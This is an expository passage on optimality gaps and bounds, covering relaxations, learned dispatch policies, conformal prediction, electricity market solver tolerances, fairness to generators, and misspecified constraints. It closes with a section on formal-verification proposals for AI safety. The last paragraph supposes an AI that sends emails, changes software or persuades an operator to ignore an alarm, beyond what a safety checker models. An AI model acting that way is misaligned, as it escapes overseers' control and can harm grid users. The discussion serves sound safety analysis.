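Brown and Smith estimated the smoothing bounds from 10,000 simulated scenarios. For geometric demand, the estimate was $599.85 with a standard error of $1.22, so the true bound could be slightly lower. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives $597.84, a valid lower bound with about 95% confidence. Quadrupling the number of scenarios would halve the standard error.

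Simulating more scenarios can't reveal or correct an error in the simulator, though. If the coin in the guessing game actually lands heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads gives an average loss of 0.4, which is less than the "lower bound" of 0.5 computed for a fair coin.

### Splitting a process that shares a resource

Some problems are too large to solve even in simplified form because many small processes compete for one resource. If ten machines share a repair crew and each machine can be in one of five states, there are almost 10 million combinations of states. A Lagrangian relaxation replaces the limit on the crew's time with a penalty for using it, so each machine becomes a separate problem with five states.

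Suppose two shops share one delivery van. Each day, each shop has a 50% chance of receiving an urgent order worth $10, and the van can deliver only one. At least one order arrives on three days out of four, so the best policy earns $7.50 a day on average.

To get an upper bound on earnings, charge each shop a price λ between $0 and $10 per delivery, drop the limit on deliveries, and add back λ for the one delivery that the van could make. Each shop now has a delivery made whenever it has an order, so the total is

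λ + 2 × ½ × (10 − λ) = 10.

Every price in this range gives a bound of $10, a third more than the best policy earns. The relaxation in effect limits deliveries only on average, so it allows two deliveries on a busy day if there are none on a quiet day. The relative gap is smaller in larger systems. With 200 shops and 100 vans, the bound is $1,000 and the best policy earns about $972. By contrast, full foresight gives a bound of exactly $7.50 for the two shops, because today's delivery doesn't affect tomorrow's, so knowing future orders doesn't help.

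Linear programs can bound the value of such systems by estimating it as a sum of values for the parts, while still enforcing the shared limit in every combination of states. According to *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026), earlier work proved that these bounds are tighter than Lagrangian ones but take more computation. *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2025) extends the Lagrangian bound to planners that can't observe the state of each part directly, such as a crew that has to guess a machine's condition.

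The two kinds of relaxation can also be combined. Brown and Smith show that future values from a relaxed model can supply the penalty for an information relaxation, and that the resulting bound is never looser than the relaxed model's own. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) uses this approach to improve Lagrangian bounds, sometimes significantly.

### Learned policies measured against bounds

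*Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that runs 300 electric taxis in a simulated Manhattan. Every five minutes, the policy assigns taxis to trips, moves them among ten regions or sends them to charge. The simulator uses New York trip records from July 2022.

The upper bound comes from a linear program that models the fleet as a fluid, so any fraction of the taxis can go anywhere. The program replaces random trip requests with their averages. The researchers proved that no policy can earn more than the program's optimum in the long run.

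| Policy | Average daily reward | Share of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | $390,000 | 91% |
| Learned policy, never moving empty taxis | $385,000 | 89% |
| Choosing the better-charged of the two nearest taxis | $345,000 | 81% |
| Following the fluid solution | $295,000 | 69% |
| Upper bound | $430,000 | 100% |

The best possible policy could therefore earn at most about 10% more than the learned one in this simulator. Some of that 10% is probably looseness in the bound, since the fluid model ignores random fluctuations in demand. With 1,200 taxis, following the fluid solution earned 81% of the bound instead of 69%, which fits the pattern in the van example. Computing the bound requires no simulation, so the only sampling error is in the policies' rewards. But the model assumes that demand follows the same pattern every day, and the bound doesn't apply to a city where that is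 false.

*Latency-Aware Bid Acceptance under Operational Feasibility* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) studies a trucking firm that receives offers of loads over 72 hours and must accept or reject each one immediately. The paper computes an upper bound by assuming that the planner sees every offer in advance. It also puts a price on each load, which allows each truck's schedule to be solved separately. The schedules still respect drivers' hours and the order of trips. This bound was 20.7% tighter than a simpler linear one when truck supply was tight and 39.3% tighter when trucks were scarce.

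Chandrasekaran's headline scores are instead relative to a slow policy that simulates the results of accepting and rejecting before each decision. A fast linear model earned 94.2% of that policy's profit in the first setting and 89.3% in the second. These are reference gaps, so they don't bound how far either policy is from the optimum.

Inventory problems allow a stricter test because the optimal cost, or a close bound on it, is known for some of them. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, trained networks by calculating how small changes in each order would have changed the total cost of past scenarios. Across four types of problem, their average gaps from the optimal cost or bound were below 0.03%, 0.25%, 0.35% and 0.15%. An earlier study with a general-purpose learning method had reported gaps of 3.0%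 to 6.7% on six fairly small problems, even after choosing the best of 250 training settings for each. Alvo and colleagues also used sales data from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, but the optimal cost there is unknown, so they could show only that their policies beat other heuristics.

Another option is to build tasks whose optimal policy and cost are known in advance, as *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) does for control. When a simulation stops early, the benchmark adds the known optimal cost of continuing from the final state, so an optimal policy scores a gap of zero. The gap measures a policy's excess cost with no error from a loose bound, but only on the constructed tasks.

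### Tightening a gap with past cases

A statistical method called conformal prediction can also tighten a loose lower bound on a deterministic problem. Suppose an operator has solved 99 past dispatch problems exactly and measured how far each optimum was above its proven lower bound. The operator sorts the 99 distances and adds the tenth smallest to the lower bound of a new problem. If the new problem is drawn from the same source, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of being among the ten smallest, so the raised bound is valid with 90% probability.

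If the proven bound is 100, the tenth smallest distance is 4 and a plan costs 106, the gap falls from 6% to 1.9%.

Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence through Conformal Prediction*, applied a more elaborate version to economic dispatch. It starts with a dispatch and a lower bound from two networks, as the system of Klamkin and colleagues does, and narrows the interval between the dispatch's cost (the upper bound) and the lower bound:

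1. Use solved examples to measure how far the optimum usually lies from each bound. Either end of the new interval can be estimated from either bound, which gives four candidate intervals.
2. Widen or narrow each candidate by a fixed amount at both ends until it contains the optimum in 90% of a separate set of calibration cases.
3. Choose the candidate with the smallest average width.
4. Remove any part outside the original bounds. This never excludes the optimum, which always lies between them.

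They trained the networks on 40,000 cases for each of three grids, calibrated the intervals on 5,000 and tested them on another 5,000, repeating this for ten random splits of the data. The widths are percentages of the optimal cost.

| Grid | Proven interval | 97.5% interval | 90% interval | Test cases covered by the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 buses | 0.410% | 0.239% | 0.187% | 90.3% |
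| 118 buses | 0.281% | 0.143% | 0.103% | 90.0% |
| 1,354 buses | 3.949% | 1.205% | 1.037% | 89.7% |

The improvement on the 1,354-bus grid is large partly because the neural networks trained for it performed poorly. Li and colleagues attribute the dispatch network's high average error on this grid mainly to one of the ten splits, where training went badly.

Choosing among four candidates slightly weakens the theorem's coverage guarantee, to about 88% for a 90% target with 5,000 calibration cases. The theorem also assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. On the largest grid, the overall demand level in the data ranged from 80% to 105% of its base value. If a heatwave pushed it to 120%, the proven bounds would still hold, but the coverage guarantee would no longer apply.

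Even without such a change, the 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, and coverage can be much lower for some groups. In an early version of the method, the intervals contained the optimum in only about half of the 5% of test cases with the tightest proven bounds, because narrowing by a fixed amount had removed most or all of those intervals. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by setting a minimum width and leaving already narrower intervals unchanged, but this doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for every group. An operator who accepts only the dispatches with the smallest calibrated gaps is also selecting a group, and more than 10% of its intervals could miss the optimum.

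An interval that misses the optimum makes a dispatch look better than it is only if the optimum lies below the interval. Even then, the proven lower bound limits how much better it can look. Li and colleagues propose the calibrated intervals mainly for deciding which problems should get more computing time, where an occasional mistake wastes some computation or ends a search too early.

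## Gap tolerances in deployed systems and what they leave unchecked

Electricity market operators accept schedules every day because a solver has proved that their optimality gap is small. Generating firms submit offers for the next day, and the operator decides which generators will run in each hour, a problem called unit commitment. This is written as a mixed-integer program with a variable for each generator and hour, equal to 1 if the generator is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints include the limits of the power lines, each generator's minimum output and the time it must stay on once started. As Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs explain in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, the solver stops when the schedule's cost is within a set tolerance of the lower bound, or when it runs out of time.

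Operators used to rely on Lagrangian relaxation, followed by heuristics that turned its answer into a workable schedule. A 1989 industry report described mixed-integer programming as "theoretically complicated and computationally cumbersome". According to a history of these markets by Eldridge (2018), which quotes that report, the US operator PJM later switched to mixed-integer programming and saved $90 million a year in production costs.

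### Tolerances and time limits

MISO runs the electricity market in 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. Chen, Casto and colleagues (2015) report in *Day-ahead Market Clearing Software Performance Improvement* that its day-ahead solver had a gap tolerance of 0.1% and a time limit of 20 minutes at the time. The problem covered 1,401 generating units. Without limits on power lines, the solver needed about 100 seconds, but with many line limits and financial trades it sometimes ran out of time with a large gap remaining. Starting from a better schedule did not always make it faster. A learned planner that supplied a good first schedule might therefore save little time if the solver still had to raise the bound.

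The lower bound was also the obstacle in later work at MISO. In *MISO R&D on Improving Market Clearing Software for Future Market Enhancements*, Chen and Harrison (2018) report that the solver's bound was good enough to prove a gap of 0.5% but needed to improve to reach 0.1% sooner. Chen (2020) tested a prototype with a more detailed model of gas plants. With one solver setting, 4 of 99 sample cases still had a gap of 99% after 30 minutes, but a combination of settings left no large gaps.

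Shorter scheduling intervals make the problem harder because they multiply the number of decisions. In Pan (2020), a standard solver took between 3.4 and 17.5 hours on five hard cases with 15-minute intervals. HIPPO, which runs about ten algorithms at once, took 15 to 28 minutes when it started from an hourly schedule. It stopped when the gap fell to 0.1% or $24,000.

Europe's shared day-ahead market covers 27 countries and maximises economic surplus, which is the value of electricity to buyers minus its cost to sellers, as stated in their bids and offers. Its operators raised the time limit from 17 to 30 minutes in September 2025, when they introduced 15-minute products. According to the NEMO Committee's *CACM Annual Report 2025*, the average gap at the end of a run was €25,247, or 0.000215% of the surplus, and the largest was 0.0021%. These figures start in March 2025, when the market began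 reporting them. Some of the solutions may still have been optimal.

Even with gaps this small, running the program twice on the same data can give different results. On average, 98.81% of the compared prices and quantities were equal in both runs, and on the worst day 93.16% were. The size of the differences averaged 0.40% and reached 6.78%. Small variations in computing speed can change the order in which the program explores cases, and therefore which schedule it has when time runs out. With an internal clock that fixes this order, every compared value was equal in both runs. The clock makes the choice of schedule reproducible, but it gives no reason to prefer that schedule to another of almost equal value.

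In January 2026, the Texas operator, ERCOT, tightened its gap tolerance after a small gap caused visible problems. A recent redesign had added on-off decisions to its real-time dispatch. The program then dispatched some generators below their most profitable output, although their own limits allowed more. In rare cases, it also put a price on a power line's limit when the flow was below that limit. An exactly optimal dispatch would set that price to zero, because a positive price on a limit that hasn't been reached leaves the lower bound below the cost.

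ERCOT's *Tuning of Optimization Solver Configurations for SCED under RTC+B* (2026) rules out software errors and attributes the problems to the solver's settings and possibly its algorithm. On January 8, ERCOT reduced the tolerance from 0.01% to 0.00001% and switched to a different algorithm for the linear programs. None of the problems appeared in tests of the new configuration. Because ERCOT made both changes at once, the published results don't show how much the tighter tolerance contributed.

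### Near-optimal schedules and the firms they pay

A small difference in total cost can hide a large difference for one firm. At MISO, the solver might leave a small wind farm off even though it offers power for free, because running it would reduce total cost by much less than the tolerance. Chen and colleagues add that operators spent a long time examining units scheduled to run at a loss, partly because the generators' owners might dispute the result.

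Prices can magnify these differences. Once the on-off decisions are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, and the multiplier on each hour's demand constraint sets that hour's electricity price. A different schedule can therefore change what every generator earns, including those whose output stays the same.

Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, used data from New England's grid operator to measure how much prices can differ between schedules with nearly equal costs. In a simplified model with 276 generators, the cheapest schedule cost $8,074,003. The first schedule the solver found cost $398 (0.005%) more, but its price for one hour was $114.95 per megawatt-hour instead of $59.72. Demand was above 9,000 megawatt-hours in every hour, so buyers would have paid at least roughly half a million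 dollars more for that hour.

Two of the generators had submitted identical costs and limits. In the optimal schedule, they ran for the same hours and each lost $90.70 per megawatt-hour. In each of the five near-optimal schedules, only one of them ran and made that loss.

Most US operators make extra payments to generators that would otherwise run at a loss. In the simplified model, these payments reduced the differences in profit to at most $0.02 per megawatt-hour. They worked less well in a fuller model with power lines, several kinds of reserve and bids from buyers. The solver found 38 schedules for the fuller model before it found the optimum, and the table compares six of them with the optimal schedule, after the extra payments.

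| Schedule | Shortfall from optimal surplus | Average change in profit per MWh | Largest change in profit per MWh | Largest change in an hourly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | $0.44 | $3.07 | 7.1% |
| 17th | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 | 7.2% |
| 20th | 0.06% | $0.20 | $5.61 | 5.0% |
| 31st | 0.003% | $0.01 | $0.73 | 0.5% |
| 34th | 0.001% | $0.26 | $1.08 | 4.6% |
| 38th | 0.0000008% | $0.01 | $0.07 | 1.4% |

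The 20th schedule was closer to optimal than the 17th but changed profits much more. The last schedule was nine cents short of the maximum surplus, but one hourly price was still 1.4% off. Sioshansi and colleagues conclude that a smaller gap does not guarantee a fairer distribution and that only complete optimality would remove the problem. They acknowledge in a footnote that even complete optimality does not remove it when several schedules are optimal.

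### Prices that depend less on the schedule

Eldridge and colleagues reply that the size of these shifts depends on how the operator sets prices. They give an example with 15 generators of 25 megawatts (MW) each and a demand of just over 225 MW for one hour:

- Five flexible generators cost $10 per megawatt-hour.
- Five cost $15 but must run at full output or not at all.
- Five flexible generators cost $25.

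Five schedules tie for the lowest cost. Each uses all five $10 generators, a tiny amount from a $25 generator and four of the five $15 generators, leaving out a different one each time. If the operator sets the price at $25, the cost of the last bit of power, each $15 generator that runs earns $250 and the one left out earns nothing. Because all five schedules are optimal, reducing the gap does not determine which firm loses the $250.

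The same price also gives a lower bound, by the method used earlier for economic dispatch. Ignoring the tiny amount above 225 MW, a price of $25 gives

25 × 225 − 125 × (25 − 10) − 125 × (25 − 15) = $2,500.

The schedule costs $2,750, so the gap at this price is $250, exactly the profit that the idle generator missed. At a price of $15, the bound is

15 × 225 − 125 × (15 − 10) = $2,750.

The gap is now zero, and the $15 generators earn nothing whether they run or not. The operator makes a small extra payment to the $25 generator to cover its cost.

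In general, for any set of prices, the schedule's cost minus the bound equals the total profit generators miss by following the schedule instead of their own most profitable plans, plus the value of any slack in the shared constraints at those prices. Prices that give a tight bound therefore leave generators with little reason to object to the schedule.

Eldridge and colleagues use this relationship to calculate an upper limit on how much money moves when the operator picks a near-optimal schedule. If the prices come from a relaxation, they don't depend on which schedule the solver finds. In that case, the absolute changes in every generator's profit and in consumers' surplus add up to at most twice the schedule's excess cost plus four times the distance between the optimum and the bound at those prices.

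The tests compared prices taken the usual way, from the chosen schedule, with prices from a tight relaxation. The table gives the average shift as a share of the lower bound on total cost.

| Test system | Prices from the chosen schedule | Prices from a tight relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 96 generators | 10.1% | 0.12% |
| About 1,000 generators | 0.80% | 0.01% |

A looser relaxation gave an average shift of 2.28% on the smaller system, so the quality of the relaxation matters here as well. Changing the prices also redistributes money. In the 15-generator example, a price of $15 cuts each $10 generator's profit from $375 to $125. Eldridge and colleagues do not recommend a new market design and report no consensus on which pricing method is best overall.

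### Scheduling rules in computing clusters

A computing cluster has to place jobs on machines with enough free processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory, no other job can use its remaining processors. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to evolve programs, as FunSearch does. AlphaEvolve produced a short scoring rule for placing jobs in Google's data centres. The AlphaEvolve paper reports that this rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average.

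Google measured this 0.7% gain against the rule it was already using, first in a simulator with past workloads and then in operation. The gain is valuable at Google's scale, but it does not show how far the new rule is from the best possible one. Google also preferred the code to a neural network because engineers could read and debug it, but readable code does not provide a bound on that distance.

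Suppose each machine has 10 units of processor capacity and 10 of memory. Two jobs each need 8 units of processor capacity and 2 of memory, and two others each need 2 of processor capacity and 8 of memory. If an old rule uses four machines and a new one uses three, the new rule saves 25%. The jobs need 20 units of processor capacity in total, so no placement can use fewer than two machines. The new rule still uses 50% more machines than this lower bound, which could be met by putting one job of each kind on each machine.

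Google could compute a similar bound for a recorded day of jobs, although the advantage of foresight might make it loose.

### Wrong data and missing objectives

A market's gap is calculated from costs in the operator's model, and the data in that model can be much less accurate than a small gap might suggest. In 2018, MISO allowed generators a performance tolerance of 8%, partly because its models of them were inaccurate, according to Chen and Harrison. The tolerance applies to individual generators, so it isn't directly comparable with a 0.1% gap in total cost. Still, with such inaccuracies, a schedule within 0.1% of the lowest cost in the model can turn out differently in practice.

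Data can also be out of date. In its operating manual for the day-ahead market, ERCOT (2026) tells staff to check the incoming data and published forecasts between 5 and 6 a.m. If that day's fuel price is missing, the system uses the most recent valid one, so the solver can prove a tiny gap for a schedule based on yesterday's price. Operators also adjust schedules by hand when they doubt a forecast or worry about reliability, and the original gap does not cover those changes.

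The costs come from firms with an interest in the result. A generator's offer may differ from its true cost, and extra payments can encourage this. Eldridge and colleagues mention JP Morgan's conduct in California's electricity market, which led to a $410 million settlement. In their 15-generator example, they calculate that pricing from the chosen schedule gives firms a reason to bid strategically, which raises the expected cost by 1.4%. A solver can still reach a gap of zero with the distorted offers.

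The objective may also leave out something people care about. When demand is fixed, it is usually the cost of generation, not what consumers pay. In the simplified New England model, the optimal schedule cost $8.1 million, but consumers paid $17.3 million. The schedule that cost $398 more could raise their payments by over a thousand times that amount, so a very small gap in generation cost doesn't ensure a small gap in consumers' bills.

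### Two rosters within 1% of the bound

Suppose a hospital must cover 20 night shifts with four nurses. Ana lives nearby and costs $500 per shift. Ben, Cara and Dev each cost $504 because they receive a $4 travel allowance. Every shift costs at least $500, so the lower bound on the total cost is $10,000.

| Roster | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Cost | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 20 nights | 0 | 0 | 0 | $10,000 | 0% |
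| Equal | 5 nights | 5 | 5 | 5 | $10,060 | 0.6% |

A solver with a 1% tolerance could return either the roster that gives Ana every night shift or the one that divides the night shifts equally for an extra $60. A tighter tolerance would be worse for Ana. At 0.1%, the cost could be at most $10,010, so the other nurses could work no more than two nights between them and Ana would have to work at least 18.

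The hospital can reply that it should have included a limit on night shifts. If no nurse may work more than five night shifts, the equal roster is the only feasible one. The bound rises to $10,060, because at most five shifts can cost $500 and the other 15 must cost at least $504. The certified gap is zero again, and the proof now covers the new rule. The comparison also shows that the limit costs $60, which may make the limit easier to agree to.

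This reply works for any requirement that someone can state precisely and add before solving. But the new rule still lets the solver give Ana five nights in a row, and the hospital can only rule that out if someone thinks of it. If the staff instead ask for at most four nights each, no roster covers all 20 shifts. The hospital then has to hire someone, leave some nights uncovered or allow exceptions at a penalty. A solver can optimise once the hospital sets the penalty, but it cannot prove that the penalty strikes the right balance between money and rest.

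Some unfairness arises because the operator has to choose between identical generators on any given day. In the 15-generator example, one of five identical generators must stay off, and the total cost that day is the same whichever one it is. To treat the firms more fairly, the operator could rotate the choice over several days, pick at random, or change the prices so that the firm left out loses no money.

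### A constraint that missed its purpose

A constraint can also fail to enforce the requirement it was written for. Chen and Harrison describe a case at MISO involving spare generating capacity, or reserve. If the largest generator in one zone failed, the zone would need to import more power, but the flow on the lines into it was supposed to stay below 750 MW. One approach was to require a minimum amount of reserve inside the zone.

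| Rule for the zone | Flow after the failure | Price of fast reserve in the zone |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 838.67 MW | $7.00 |
| At least 84 MW of reserve | 837.84 MW | $18.35 |
| At least 284 MW of reserve | 841.12 MW | $1,106.50 |
| Limit on the flow itself | 750.00 MW | $15.31 |

The 284 MW requirement made the problem slightly worse. Generators in the zone held back output to provide reserve, so the zone imported more power even before the failure. The requirement also created a shortage that pushed up the price of reserve. A solver could have proved a schedule optimal under any of the first three rules, even though the flow after a failure would have exceeded 750 MW in each case.

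The rule in the last row worked because it limited the flow after the failure, which the operator wanted to control. MISO had introduced constraints of this kind in 2011. The case supports the view that a better constraint can repair a bad specification, and it shows why someone has to check that a constraint serves its purpose.

Turning an operator's judgment into constraints can take years. In 2015, MISO's staff kept voltages stable in certain areas by using lookup tables to decide which generators to run. Chen and colleagues had already written one such table as linear inequalities over on-off variables, but three years later Chen and Harrison still listed these constraints as an upcoming addition.

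### Proofs of safety for AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using this kind of proof to control the risks of AI more broadly. The proposed system has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. A certified schedule has similar parts, with the constraints and costs acting as the model and specification.

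Their main argument is that a proof can cover every situation the model allows, not just the ones testers try. The model can be limited to one task and represent uncertain quantities by ranges or probabilities, and experts can inspect it and correct its assumptions. An AI could help write both the model and the proof. Checking the proof would catch mistakes in it, but might not catch mistakes in the model.

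In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. Its proposed applications included electricity grids, which are a promising place to start because engineers have good equations for power flows and operators already state many safety limits as numbers.

Critics consider the model and specification the weakest parts of the proposal. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not directly to the physical world. Strong guarantees about the world would need detailed models of systems such as human biology and accurate data about their current state, which a faster verifier would not provide. Dickson doubts that researchers can obtain such models or data in the near future.

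MISO's reserve rule partly supports both sides. The specification was wrong, as the critics would expect, and a proof based on it would not have shown the overload. But the operator also had an explicit network model, which showed the overload and allowed staff to replace the rule. Such a correction is possible when the harmful outcome is a quantity the model can calculate, such as the flow on a power line.

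Checking an AI's decisions is much harder when it can act in many different ways. A checker can compare a dispatch system's choices with the grid's known limits if the system can only set generator output. But if it can also send emails, change software or persuade an operator to ignore an alarm, it can cause harm that a model of power flows has no variables to represent.
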